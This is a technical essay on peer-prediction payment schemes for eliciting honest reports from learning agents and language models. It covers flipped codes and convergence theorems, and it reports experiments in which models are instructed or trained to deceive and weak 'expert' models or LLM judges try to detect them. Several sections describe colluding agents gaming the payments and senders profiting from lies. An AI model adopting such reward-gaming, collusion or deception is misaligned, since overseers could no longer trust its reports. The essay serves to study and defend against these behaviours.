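If each agent reports one head and one tail, the determinant is 1 when their reports match on both flips and −1 when they differ on both. Otherwise it is 0. The payment is the product of the two determinants. Each averages 0.18 for honest agents, so the payment averages 0.18² = 0.032. An agent that gives the same report every time earns zero.

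Kong proves that honesty is a best strategy whatever the other agents do, provided each agent applies the same reporting rule to every task. The agents need not share a prior, and the designer doesn't need to know how their signals are related. This generality comes with drawbacks for anyone training senders. If only one agent reverses its signals, both determinants change sign and their product stays the same, so the determinant rule doesn't penalize that agent, though correlated agreement would. The payments are also sparse. Honest agents get 1 from 5.6% of batches, −1 from 2.4%, and nothing from the rest, so a learner gets little feedback.

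The requirement to use one rule for every task also matters. Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, considers agents that see all the tasks before they report. Honesty is still a best reply if the other agents treat every task alike. But two agents that both answer "heads, tails, heads, tails" earn 1 every time, while honest agents earn an average of 0.25 with perfect signals and 0.032 in the coin example.

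### Why reports alone cannot expose a flipped code

In all these multi-task schemes, two agents that both reverse their reports earn as much as two honest agents. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that this is unavoidable if the designer knows nothing about how signals arise.

Consider two worlds that are mirror images, with the prey usually in the east in one and usually in the west in the other. Hunters that reverse their signals in the eastern world send the same reports as honest hunters in the western world, and vice versa. A score that depends only on reports must be the same for both groups, so it cannot always be higher for honest hunters than for reversing ones. If it were, honest hunters in the east would score higher than reversing hunters in the east, and therefore higher than honest hunters in the west. By the same argument, honest hunters in the west would score higher than honest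 hunters in the east, which is a contradiction.

Kong and Schoenebeck's proof also shows what would help tell the codes apart. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* notes that one extra bit, which signal is more common, may be enough. If the prey is in the east 90% of the time, honest hunters say "east" in 74% of reports and reversing hunters in 26%. Miller and colleagues' scorer uses the right base rate, so it gives the honest hunters −0.56 on average and the reversing ones −0.90. However, it gives a higher score, −0.24, to hunters that always say "east". When both sides are equally likely, the base rate can't be used to tell the codes apart.

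A flipped code is often harmless, because hunters that all read it the same way catch just as much prey. It matters when someone outside the group has to read the messages. Kong and colleagues describe a company that buys labels for medical images from several hospitals. If all the hospitals swap "benign" and "malignant", they are still paid in full, but every label the company buys is wrong. An engineer who supervises agents by reading their messages has the same problem.

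New partners have this problem too. If two hunting teams each settle on a code for east and west by chance, their codes will differ half the time. A small grid of 25 cells has about 1.6 × 10²⁵ possible codes, so a hunter moved to another team would almost certainly misread its new teammates.

Dasgupta and Ghosh call joint reversal unnatural and risky, and Shnayder and colleagues add that it takes coordination and brings no benefit. These arguments are reassuring about people, who already know what "benign" means, but much less so about neural networks that start from random weights, because their messages have no established meaning to reverse.

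### Fixing the meaning from outside

The simplest remedy is to translate the code after training. If the agents consistently reverse their signals, a designer who knows the true state on a few occasions can detect this by comparing it with their reports. When signals are right 80% of the time, a designer who goes with the majority of five such comparisons identifies one agent's code correctly with 94% probability, and with eleven the probability is 99%. This works only if the code stays fixed afterwards.

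Known answers can also change the incentives. Suppose one verifier in ten is a trusted agent that always reports honestly, with signals as good as everyone else's. Under correlated agreement:

- If all the other agents always say "heads", each earns zero. One that becomes honest earns 0.018, because it profits whenever it meets the trusted verifier.
- If all the other agents reverse their signals, each earns 0.144. One that becomes honest earns −0.144.

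A small share of trusted verifiers is therefore enough to keep agents from settling on constant reports. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove this for any positive share, even if the designer doesn't know which agents are trustworthy. But under Miller and colleagues' logarithmic score, more than 74% of verifiers would have to be trusted. Flipped codes, in which all agents reverse their reports, are harder to prevent. Agents now score higher if everyone is honest (0.18) than if everyone reverses (0.144), but no agent gains by switching to honesty on its own. The designer would need a majority of verifiers to be trusted, or would have to identify the trusted ones and weight their scores more than nine times as heavily as the others'.

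A verifier's action can also fix what a message means. If the scorer pairs the word "east" with the move east, a hunter that has seen the prey cannot reverse its move without losing the catch, so reversed messages earn −0.18 even if every sender uses them. Truthful self-play fixes meaning in this way because it scores messages against moves, as long as verifiers act on what they have seen themselves. A designer could also train a listener on known states and then freeze it, so that senders have to adapt to its code. But a frozen listener cannot learn to ignore lies, and the selfish robot in Blumenkamp and Prorok's experiment profited from teammates with this weakness.

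Agents that communicate in ordinary language start with a code they share with people. They would all have to change it together to gain anything. But if their usage did drift, correlated agreement would give them no reason to return to ordinary usage.

### A prey that moves slowly

These methods assume many similar, independent tasks. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) lists this as the assumption that lets multi-task mechanisms work without prior knowledge of how signals are related. Photographs in a random order can satisfy this assumption, but successive steps of a hunt usually cannot, because the prey is probably still where it was a moment ago.

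*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* uses a step-by-step version of correlated agreement. An agent gets 1 if its report agrees with its partner's current report and loses 1 if it agrees with the partner's previous report. Suppose the prey changes sides with probability s at each step, and each hunter gets a fresh signal that is right 80% of the time. Honest hunters agree with their partner's current report 68% of the time and with the previous one with probability 0.5 + 0.18(1 − 2s). Their average payment is the difference, 0.36s.

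| Chance that the prey changes sides | Agreement with previous report | Honest payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.180 |
| 0.1 | 0.644 | 0.036 |
| 0.01 | 0.676 | 0.0036 |

In the last row, the designer would have to multiply the payments by 50 to restore the original incentive. This would also multiply the noise by 50, and the standard deviation of a single payment before scaling is still 0.57, compared with 0.68 in the first row.

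A worse problem arises if hunters hear each other's messages. A hunter that contradicts its partner's last report never incurs the deduction, and it earns 1 whenever the partner changes its report. A hunter that repeats the last report never earns more than zero, so contradicting it is the best policy whatever the hunter has seen. Against an honest partner, this policy earns 0.50 when s is 0.5 and 0.32 when s is 0.01, far more than honesty earns in both cases. The learners in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* cannot discover this policy because they use past rewards to choose among four fixed rules, none of which uses the partner's last report.

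Comparing reports from further apart helps only if the hunt lasts long enough. At s = 0.01, even a gap of 20 steps raises the honest payment to only 0.06, and the episodes Ohsawa lists are only 20 steps long. A simulation allows a better baseline. The training program can run many hunts at once and calculate the deduction from the partner's report at the same step of a different hunt, which the sender has not heard. If the hunts are independent and start in the same way, honest hunters earn the full 0.18 again. A hunter no longer gains by contradicting the last report when its partner is honest, and hunters that alternate words on a fixed schedule earn zero.

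### Agreeing on something else

Even with a sound baseline, agents can earn more by reporting something they both see clearly than by answering the question. Shnayder and colleagues mention students who grade essays by length and labellers who go by the colour of the top-left pixel. If that pixel is bright in half of all pictures, two labellers who report its brightness always agree on the same picture and agree on different pictures half the time, so they earn 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest agents in the coin example. This doesn't meet the definition of an uninformative equilibrium, because their reports depend on what they observed, but the designer may learn nothing about the question. Gao and colleagues proposed spot checks against the truth partly because of this problem.

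Agents that exchange messages can create such a shared signal themselves. Suppose one hunter opens each hunt with a random word and all of them repeat it until the end. They always agree within a hunt and agree half the time across hunts, so the improved baseline pays them 0.50 per step as well. Kong's mechanism rules this out by requiring agents to finish their tasks without communicating, but the hunters have to communicate, because the payments are meant to make their messages honest. Payments that sum to zero would cancel the extra income from repeating the word. The hunters' only reason to report honestly would then be that it helps them catch the prey.

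## Whether learning agents arrive at honest reporting

When two agents are both honest, correlated agreement gives neither a reason to change. But agents that start with random habits may not learn to reach that equilibrium. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that some simple learners reach either honest reporting or a shared flipped code, in which both agents report the opposite of what they observe. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2022, and a correction to the theorem followed in November 2026.

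### Two learners and four rules

In the paper's model, Alice and Bob play many rounds. In each round, both receive one of two signals and send one of two reports. The payment is the step-by-step version of correlated agreement, with 1 for matching the partner's current report and −1 for matching the previous one. Before each round, an agent picks one of four rules:

- report honestly
- report the opposite
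- always say "heads"
- always say "tails"

Afterwards, the agent calculates what each rule would have earned against the partner's actual reports and adds the result to a running total for that rule. These four totals alone determine how likely the agent is to pick each rule next.

Multiplicative weights is a well-known learning method of this kind. Every rule starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies the weight by e^(ηr), where r is what the rule would have earned and η sets the speed of learning. The chance of picking a rule is its share of the total weight. If η is ln 2, a payment of 1 doubles the weight and a payment of −1 halves it, which is easy to follow by hand. Suppose Bob's opening report is "tails" and the next five rounds go like this:

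| Round | Alice sees | Bob reports | Total, honest | Total, opposite | Total, always "heads" | Total, always "tails" | Chance that Alice is honest next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | tails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| 1 | heads | heads | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 40% |
| 2 | tails | tails | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| 3 | tails | tails | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| 4 | tails | heads | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 40% |
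| 5 | tails | tails | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 64% |

In round 1, an honest report matches Bob's "heads" and differs from his earlier "tails", so honesty earns 1. Always saying "heads" also earns 1, and the other two rules lose 1. The weights are now 2, ½, 2 and ½, so honesty has 2 out of 5, or 40%. In round 2, Alice sees tails, so honesty earns 1 again and "always heads" loses 1. In round 3, Bob repeats his previous report, so any report matches either both of his last two reports or neither, and every rule earns zero. In round 4, the two signals disagree, and honesty loses 1.

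The total for a rule that always gives the same report stays between −1 and 1. "Always heads", for example, gains 1 when Bob switches to "heads" and loses 1 when he switches back. The total for honesty has no such limit. If Bob is honest and signals are right 80% of the time, it grows by 0.18 per round on average. Alice is honest about 93% of the time once it reaches 5, and about 99.8% once it reaches 10. If Bob always reports the opposite of what he sees, the total for honesty falls at the same rate, and Alice learns to report the opposite of what she sees.

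### Why low regret is not enough

Researchers often judge a learning method by its regret, which is the total the best single rule would have earned minus the total the agent earned. Suppose Alice used the opposite rule in round 1, "always heads" in round 3 and honesty in the other three rounds, and earned −1, 1, 0, −1 and 1, a total of zero. Honesty in every round would have earned 2, so her regret is 2. A method has "no regret" if its expected regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

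The payments reward honesty, but agents with no regret need not end up honest. If Alice and Bob both say "heads" in every round, each earns 1 − 1 = 0. Alice would also have earned zero with any of the other three rules, because Bob's reports never change. She therefore has zero regret even though her reports contain no information.

*Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* proves that changing the payments so that constant reports lose money cannot solve the problem in general. For every payment rule based on a fixed number of recent rounds, some pair of no-regret methods never becomes honest. In the proof, both agents ignore their signals and make up fake ones with the same frequencies of heads and tails. They divide the rounds into longer and longer blocks, apply the four rules to the fake signals, and shift towards rules that would have done well in earlier blocks. Bob's reports are unrelated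 to Alice's real signals, so using those signals would not have earned her any more. Her expected regret over T rounds grows no faster than T^(3/4), so her average regret per round shrinks to zero.

Conversely, agents that converge to honesty under correlated agreement have no regret. High regret therefore shows that the agents have not converged to honesty, but low regret is not evidence that they have.

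### What the convergence theorem requires

The paper's positive result is that two learners paid by correlated agreement will, with probability 1, eventually settle on a shared code. From some round onwards, either both always report honestly or both always report the opposite. The theorem has these conditions:

1. There are two agents and two possible signals.
2. Each round's pair of signals comes from the same distribution, independently of earlier rounds.
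3. The two signals are positively correlated. (The proof also needs every combination of signals to occur sometimes.)
4. An agent's chances of picking each rule depend only on the four running totals, and the function that turns totals into chances never changes.
5. That function treats the rules alike, so swapping two totals swaps the corresponding chances.
6. A rule with a higher total is at least as likely as one with a lower total.
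7. As one rule's lead over all the others grows without limit, its chance approaches 1.
8. The chance of picking any other rule falls fast enough as the lead grows. If the lead is x, this chance must stay below some function q(x) that never rises and has a finite integral.

The agents may use different functions as long as both meet these conditions. Multiplicative weights with a fixed learning speed qualifies, because the chance of leaving the best rule is at most 3e^(−ηx). "Follow the leader", which always picks the rule with the highest total, also qualifies. "Follow the perturbed leader", which adds random noise to the totals before comparing them, qualifies if the noise is bounded.

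### How the proof works

The first of the proof's four steps shows that agents never stop trying rules that use their signals, though they may say "heads" for a while regardless of what they see. The totals for the constant rules stay between −1 and 1. The totals for honesty and its opposite always sum to zero, so at any time at least one of them is not negative. The proof shows that each agent picks that rule with a probability of at least one quarter.

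Next, the proof rules out a permanent mismatch in which Alice is honest and Bob reports the opposite. In the coin example, their reports then match only 32% of the time, so Alice's total for honesty falls by 0.18 per round, and Bob's total for the opposite rule falls too. Eventually at least one of them loses its strong preference. This does not guarantee agreement, because both have the same reason to switch, and switching together would leave them mismatched again.

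The third step of the proof shows that chance eventually ends this deadlock. From any state without a strong mismatch, some sequence of signals and choices leads both agents to strongly prefer the same code. This sequence has a fixed positive probability, and the agents get infinitely many attempts, so it eventually happens.

Finally, the proof shows that such a shared preference tends to last. Each agent now earns more by keeping to the code, so the code's lead grows on average. A run of bad luck could still wipe out the lead, but the probability of this falls exponentially with the size of the lead. If it happens, the agents go through the earlier steps again, and with probability 1 they eventually form a shared preference that lasts forever.

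This argument doesn't give a useful estimate of how long learning takes. For the coin example, the proof's lower bound on the probability of the lucky run is less than 10^(−60,000). Real learners should need far less luck, since the proof counts only one specific way of reaching agreement.

### Half of all runs end in the flipped code

Honesty and the flipped code both count as success under the theorem, and the learning process rewards them equally. If two agents who became honest had instead picked the opposite rule wherever they picked honesty, and "tails" wherever they picked "heads", all their reports would have been reversed. The same reports would still have matched, so every payment would have been the same. If all four totals start at zero and the first round favours neither word, the two runs are equally likely, so exactly half of all pairs settle on the flipped code, however accurate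 their signals are.

This does not guarantee that a listener will understand the reports, because nobody in the model acts on them and the payments train only the reporting. A hunter's companion has to learn to read the code in some other way, for instance from the reward for catching prey. It can learn this because a settled code is consistent.

A designer can influence which code the agents settle on by giving honesty a higher starting total than the other rules. If both agents begin with a total of 5 for honesty, −5 for its opposite and zero for the constant rules, each is honest in the first round with a probability of about 94%, and the payments then reinforce honesty. The theorem requires agents to treat the rules alike only in how they respond to totals, so the starting totals can differ.

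### The correction of November 2026

The original theorem in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* lacked the condition on how fast exploration dies out. The paper added it in a revision dated 12 November 2026, after Sergey Alexeev identified an error.

Suppose that in each round an agent departs from its best rule with probability 1/(1 + x), where x is that rule's lead. This probability approaches zero as the lead grows, which satisfied the original conditions. But if the lead grows by 0.18 per round, the agent still departs about 13 times between rounds 1,000 and 10,000, and about 13 more times between rounds 10,000 and 100,000. The departures never stop for good, so the agent's choices don't converge in the theorem's sense. With multiplicative weights, the probability of departing shrinks exponentially as the lead grows, and the departures eventually end.

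This matters more for the mathematics than for most applications, because thirteen departures in 9,000 rounds would hardly damage communication, and they become even rarer later. The corrected theorem still covers the best-known methods in the original, at least when their settings are fixed and the noise is well-behaved.

The authors also state that the signals in their simulations broke the theorem's assumptions. The paper lists the probabilities of the four signal combinations as 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1. The original abstract of *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* said that the simulations showed convergence to the truthful strategy. The revised abstract says only that they illustrate "finite-horizon behavior".

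The researchers ran each of several learning methods 400 times for 800 rounds. The simulations still show that simple learners can settle on a shared code within a few hundred rounds under the signals the program generated. Methods settled faster when they explored less, up to a point. One method that the theorem doesn't cover, which picks a random rule with a probability that shrinks over time, also reached a shared code. The results are only weak evidence that agents keep a code permanently. The researchers counted a run as converged at a given round if the agents kept to one code from then until round 800, so the number of runs counted as converged could only rise toward the end. All the simulations together took about seven minutes on one laptop processor, so repeating them with valid signals would be easy.

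### How much honesty a population needs at the start

Learning can also take place in a large population whose members meet at random. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, studied this case. (All three also worked on extending correlated agreement to more than two answers.) Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. If xₖ is the share of the population using strategy k, Uₖ is what that strategy earns and Ū is the population average, then

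dxₖ/dt = xₖ(Uₖ − Ū).

Multiplicative weights behaves this way when its steps are very small. The researchers measured the basin of attraction of honesty, the set of starting populations that eventually become entirely honest.

Whether honesty spreads in the coin example depends on the payment rule. Suppose agents get 1 for matching each other, with no deduction, and 70% are honest while 30% always say "heads". An honest agent matches a random partner 62.6% of the time, compared with 65% for an agent that always says "heads", so honesty becomes less common until it disappears. It spreads only if more than 73.5% of agents start out honest. Miller and colleagues' logarithmic score has the same tipping point here, because it also gives one amount for a match and a lower one for a mismatch.

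Under correlated agreement, constant reports earn zero on average, while honest agents earn 0.18 times the share of agents who are honest. Honesty therefore spreads from any starting share above zero, but slowly when honest agents are rare, because they seldom meet each other. The honest share takes about ten times as long to grow from 1% to 50% as from 10% to 50%.

Shnayder and colleagues compared payment rules and found that when payments used only one task at a time, populations that were more than half honest could still end up giving the same report regardless of what they observed. A design by Jurca and Faltings removes the equilibria in which everyone gives the same report, but it leaves stable, mostly uninformative mixtures near them. Multi-task rules did much better. With two possible signals, populations under one such rule, correlated agreement, converged to honest reporting from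 every starting mixture that included some honest agents.

To test realistic cases, the researchers fitted models to the 104 online-course questions from the previous section and tried 100 random starting populations for each. Correlated agreement was among the most reliable rules. A rule that compares the answers of a task's graders with those of the whole population did about as well when each task had unlimited graders, but worse when each had three.

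The study excludes flipped codes from the available strategies because the researchers consider them unnatural. It therefore shows that learning can avoid constant reports, but not that it leads to honesty rather than a flipped code. The study also applies a tiny penalty to informed but dishonest strategies, to break ties in favour of honesty. Without this penalty, a population of networks might settle on merging similar answers, which can earn as much reward as honesty.

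### Signals with more detail than reports

Deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks choose the actions, breaks several of the theorem's conditions. Networks observe far more than two possible signals, and *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* leaves open whether any payment rule guarantees convergence when there are more than two. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, show that richer signals can change what a report means even when agents have only two reports to choose from.

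In the main example, graders label essays "high" or "low". Each grader's impression is the sum of a shared part and an individual error, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Suppose the teacher asks for "high" whenever the impression is above 1, which is true of 24% of essays. A grader whose impression is just above 1 should suspect that the essay is worse than it looks, because extreme impressions are partly due to error, so another grader has only a 34% chance of rating it "high".

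If graders get paid for simple agreement, this one should therefore say "low". The best reply to a cutoff of 1 is a cutoff of 2, the best reply to that is 4, and the graders end up calling every essay "low". Correlated agreement pushes the other way. A 34% chance of agreement is good for a label that only 24% of essays receive, so graders with impressions somewhat below 1 also gain by saying "high". The best reply to a cutoff of 1 is now about 0.27, and the next is about 0.07. (In the paper's model, only a small fraction of graders adjusts at a time, which slows the drift without changing its direction.)

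The cutoff settles at zero from any finite starting point, so learning reaches a stable and informative outcome. But at that cutoff, graders label half of the essays "high", whatever the teacher wanted. Frongillo and colleagues find the same equilibrium for Kong's determinant rule, under some restrictions on the graders' strategies. Hunters that should say "danger" only in rare emergencies could similarly drift towards saying it half the time. Their reports would still be useful to companions who learned the new meaning, but less useful for spotting emergencies.

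The researchers recover some control by asking for three levels, "low", "medium" and "high", and then converting the answers to two levels. A designer can then make more cutoffs stable by changing which pairs of answers count as agreement. This helps if the designer knows how the signals are distributed, which is harder to know for a network whose signals change as it learns.

### Learning from one payment at a time

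The theorem's agents know after each round what all four rules would have earned. A network trained by reinforcement learning normally sees only the reward for what it did. With two possible reports and no other reward, an agent can still work out from its payment what every rule would have earned, because if "heads" earned 1, "tails" would have earned −1, and if one earned zero, so would the other. With three possible reports, a single payment is no longer enough. An agent that says "east" and earns zero may not know whether its partner switched from "north" to "west" or stayed with "north", and the reports it didn't send would have earned different amounts in those two cases.

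Standard policy gradients don't fill in the missing payments even when they could. They adjust a choice only when the agent makes it, so they learn slowly about rare choices. Suppose 1% of an agent's choices are honest and the rest are split evenly between always saying "heads" and always saying "tails". If its partner behaves the same way, a basic policy gradient moves towards honesty about 67 times more slowly than replicator dynamics with the same step size. Such an agent may appear stuck on constant reports for a whole training run, even though its average change is towards honesty.

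The function that turns past payments into choices also keeps changing. A network's next update depends on its current weights, on what it has learned about other situations and often on a learning rate that falls during training. Four running totals can't summarise all this. The paper that proves the theorem suggests studying functions that change over time as a next step. Many training programs also keep some exploration permanently, so their agents never settle on one rule. But an agent that replaces 5% of its reports with random ones still sends the correct word 97.5% of the time. Self-play makes it easier for agents to agree on a code, because copies of a single network share their reporting habits and so can't settle on opposite codes.

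### A task reward can decide the direction

The theorem's agents earn nothing except the peer-prediction payments, whereas hunters also earn rewards from the hunt. Suppose a false report brings an extra 0.25 per round because the receiver believes it, and the designer multiplies the peer-prediction payments by a penalty weight β. Let b be the chance that the partner reports honestly minus the chance that it reports the opposite. In the coin example, honesty then earns more than lying by an average of

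0.36βb − 0.25.

If the partner is always honest, b is 1 and honesty earns more than lying for any β above about 0.69. But if both agents start by picking the four rules at random, b is zero, so the payments favour neither honesty nor lying on average. The task reward then makes lying the better choice, whatever the value of β. As both agents begin to lie more often, b becomes negative and the payments start to reward lying too. With β = 2, honesty earns 0.47 more than lying against an honest partner, 0.25 less against one that picks rules at random, and 0.97 less against one that always lies. A weight that would keep honest agents honest can therefore help a flipped code persist, unless chance moves the agents towards honesty early on.

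Lying does lasting harm only if the receivers keep taking messages at face value. If they learn to read each message as its opposite, senders no longer gain by lying, and the group ends up with a working code.

The designer can avoid this by making agents honest before competition begins, for example by training them on cases where the designer knows the truth. At β = 2, starting with b above 0.35 is enough. Trusted verifiers also help, but if there are only a few, the weight β has to be much larger. If one verifier in ten always reports honestly and the others start at random, b is 0.1 and β has to exceed 6.9, ten times the weight needed to keep honest agents honest.

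## Agents with different beliefs, and peer prediction for language models

Copies of one network can forecast each other because they share weights, but two language models from different companies have different weights, so one may have false beliefs about how the other tends to answer. The models then lack the common prior that peer prediction relies on, and honesty may no longer score best, as with the hunter that wrongly expected the prey in the east.

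Researchers have relaxed the assumption in stages. The 2005 mechanism needs a common prior that the scorer knows, which *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes as the simplest case. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) covers agents that share a prior the scorer does not know. According to *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018), such methods for a single question usually ask each agent for its signal and a forecast of the others' signals. The scorer rewards accurate forecasts. Some versions also penalise an agent whose forecast differs from those of agents that reported the same signal.

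That penalty assumes that agents with the same signal have the same beliefs. Suppose two hunters both see the prey in the west. One thought beforehand that both sides were equally likely, and forecasts a 0.68 probability that a companion will report "west". The other thinks the prey is in the east 90% of the time, and forecasts 0.38. Both are honest, but the scorer penalises them for disagreeing.

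Kong and Schoenebeck let agents have different priors for the same question when there are many similar questions. But multi-task methods count how often pairs of reports occur together. This works for reports like "heads" and "tails", but not for answers of several hundred words, since no two are identical.

### A small model as the forecaster

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, which Tianyi Qiu, Micah Carroll and Cameron Allen presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses a language model to make the forecasts. The paper calls this model the expert, although it can be far weaker than the models it scores. In the terms used so far, the procedure is:

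1. The sender and the verifier answer the same question separately.
2. The expert estimates the probability of the verifier's exact answer without seeing the sender's.
3. The expert reads the sender's answer and estimates the probability again.
4. The sender's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

The models take turns as sender and verifier, and a sender's total score is the sum of its scores across all verifiers and experts. A language model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, so the program can go through the verifier's answer piece by piece and add up the log probabilities the expert assigns. The prompt also includes three earlier questions with both models' answers, from which the expert can learn how each tends to answer.

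The slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* include a good test question. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many full turns does it make? The obvious answer is 3, the ratio of the radii, but going around a circle adds a turn, so the correct answer is 4. (The question appeared in the American SAT in 1982, and its setter got it wrong.)

Suppose 80% of models answer 3 and 20% answer 4. A model that believes the answer is 4 has a 40% chance of meeting a verifier that agrees, while a model that believes it is 3 has an 85% chance. If the expert knows these probabilities, a sender that believes the answer is 4 can expect these scores:

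| Sender's answer | Expert's probability of "4", before and after | Score if the verifier says 4 | Score if the verifier says 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20, then 0.40 | 0.693 | −0.288 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0.20, then 0.15 | −0.288 | 0.061 | −0.079 |

For example, if both say 4, the score is ln 0.40 − ln 0.20 = 0.693. The honest answer scores 0.183 more on average than the popular one, even though the verifier will probably say 3. A bonus for agreement would instead reward the sender for saying 3.

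Subtracting the first estimate also removes the reward for empty answers. If all models always gave the same reply, an expert that knew this would forecast it equally well before and after reading the sender's copy, and the score would be zero. (As printed, the main procedure also pairs each model with itself, which would reward unusual answers. The proofs leave these pairs out.)

### What the two theorems require

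The first theorem in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* assumes that all models and experts share a prior about how the models' answers are related. Under this assumption, answering and forecasting honestly is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. The proof shows that an honest sender's average score is the mutual information between its answer and the verifier's, and that distorting either answer cannot increase it. However, agents can still earn the same score with a flipped code, such as saying "yes" for "no" and "no" for "yes".

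The experts need to know the prior, even though the scoring program does not. An expert with 135 million parameters (adjustable weights) would have to know how the answers of two much larger models are related, and all three would have to agree on this relationship. The theorem also assumes that experts are rewarded for accurate forecasts. The researchers left this reward out of the experiments because they expected weak models not to deceive.

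The second theorem allows different priors. Each model and each expert draws its own prior independently from the same population of priors. The theorem needs two limits, both on a logarithmic scale. L₀ limits how far two agents' probabilities for the same answer can differ, and I₀ limits how much one model's answer can change the probability of another's. The numbers of models n and experts m must then satisfy

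m, n ≥ (16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) · log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers. If they do, then with probability 1 − δ, no agent can gain more than ε on average by being dishonest alone. A lie that exploits one expert's odd beliefs should fail against the average of many experts.

The formula requires very large numbers of models and experts. The researchers give the example of a question with four options, where nobody gives any option less than a 1% chance, so I₀ and L₀ are each at most about 4.6. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 7,500 models and 7,500 experts. If an answer can be any text of up to 1,023 characters, it requires more than seven million of each, even with the same limits on I₀ and L₀. The requirement may be even higher, because one step of the proof has ε² where the theorem has ε. The experiments used at most six models at a time. Such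 small pools may still do well, because the formula gives a sufficient number and not necessarily the smallest that works, but the theorem does not show that they will.

Models and experts must also come from the same population. The paper reports its best results when a tiny expert scores large models from another company, a setup that hardly meets this requirement.

Information that only one model has is another problem for a large pool. If that information doesn't help predict what any other model will say, the model gets no reward for reporting it. The researchers suggest making the pool so large and diverse that no model can be sure it is the only one with a piece of information. In the slides for *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, they call this remedy and a similar one for collusion "more like heuristics than robust solutions".

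### Honest models with the same misconception

In both theorems, an honest model is one that reports its own answer, correct or not. If the true number of turns were 3, the scores in the table would not change. A model whose own answer is a common error gets its highest average score by reporting that error.

Training on similar data therefore makes models' beliefs about each other more alike, which brings them closer to the common prior that honest reporting requires. But it also gives them the same misconceptions, which honest reports will then confirm. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although on 98.4% of questions at least one model was right.

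Adding more models increases the number of independent opinions very slowly. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation φ, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. The measured correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Kohli measured errors rather than priors, so the result does not directly contradict the second theorem, but it makes independent draws from a large population look like an optimistic description of today's models.

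*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that two models agree more on wrong answers if they come from the same company, share an architecture, or are both accurate. Choosing models from different families helps only a little. If two models each accept a share p of false claims and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept the same false claim with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). For p = 0.2, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces that probability only from 9.8% to 8.2%.

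In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured that drop in correlation when they paired models across families. They used probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to determine whether it treats a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the share of false claims that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, but with another kind it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

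A designer who doesn't know the answers can still catch some shared errors by asking models about both a claim and its opposite. If two models each accept both "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", each must have accepted a falsehood. But models that accept the false claim and reject the true one pass this check.

### Repairing a model trained to deceive

To test the score as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and used the known answers only to measure accuracy. They ran four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and told one to give false but convincing answers. The expert was SmolLM-135M, which has about a sixtieth as many parameters.

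The researchers first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then built 120,000 pairs, each with a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer to the same question, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring one. This recovered most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, they had a model rate each answer directly, a common method called LLM-as-a-judge. Training on those ratings recovered less of it, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

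The experiment shows that a tiny expert can identify a planted dishonest model among mostly honest copies well enough to train on the result. It is weaker evidence for the equilibrium in the theorems, because the researchers fixed the pairs in advance. The model never received new scores as its behaviour changed, so it could not learn to exploit the expert. Training on live scores for many rounds would be a harder test. The same training had little effect on undamaged models, so it only restored lost accuracy.

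### Weak experts and stronger liars

Qiu and colleagues also compared the two methods as lie detectors. They instructed some copies of a model to be honest and others to deceive, then measured how well each method's scores predicted which instructions a copy had received. The copies had 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and the experts and judges had between 135 million and 7 billion.

Judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened and still worked when the models were over 100 times larger than the expert. The researchers argue that a strong expert can forecast the verifier's answer without help, while a weak one has to rely on the sender. The sender's answer therefore has a large effect on the weak expert's forecast, improving it if honest and worsening it if false.

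They checked whether the expert was just rewarding answers that resembled the majority's. The pattern held with models from different families, and with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models. It also held with a model that had learned to mislead people through ordinary training on human feedback, without being told to deceive.

Detecting instructed liars is not the same as detecting wrong answers. The appendix gives the correlation between each method's scores and whether individual answers were correct, for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

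| Parameters of the expert or judge | Peer prediction | LLM-as-a-judge |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

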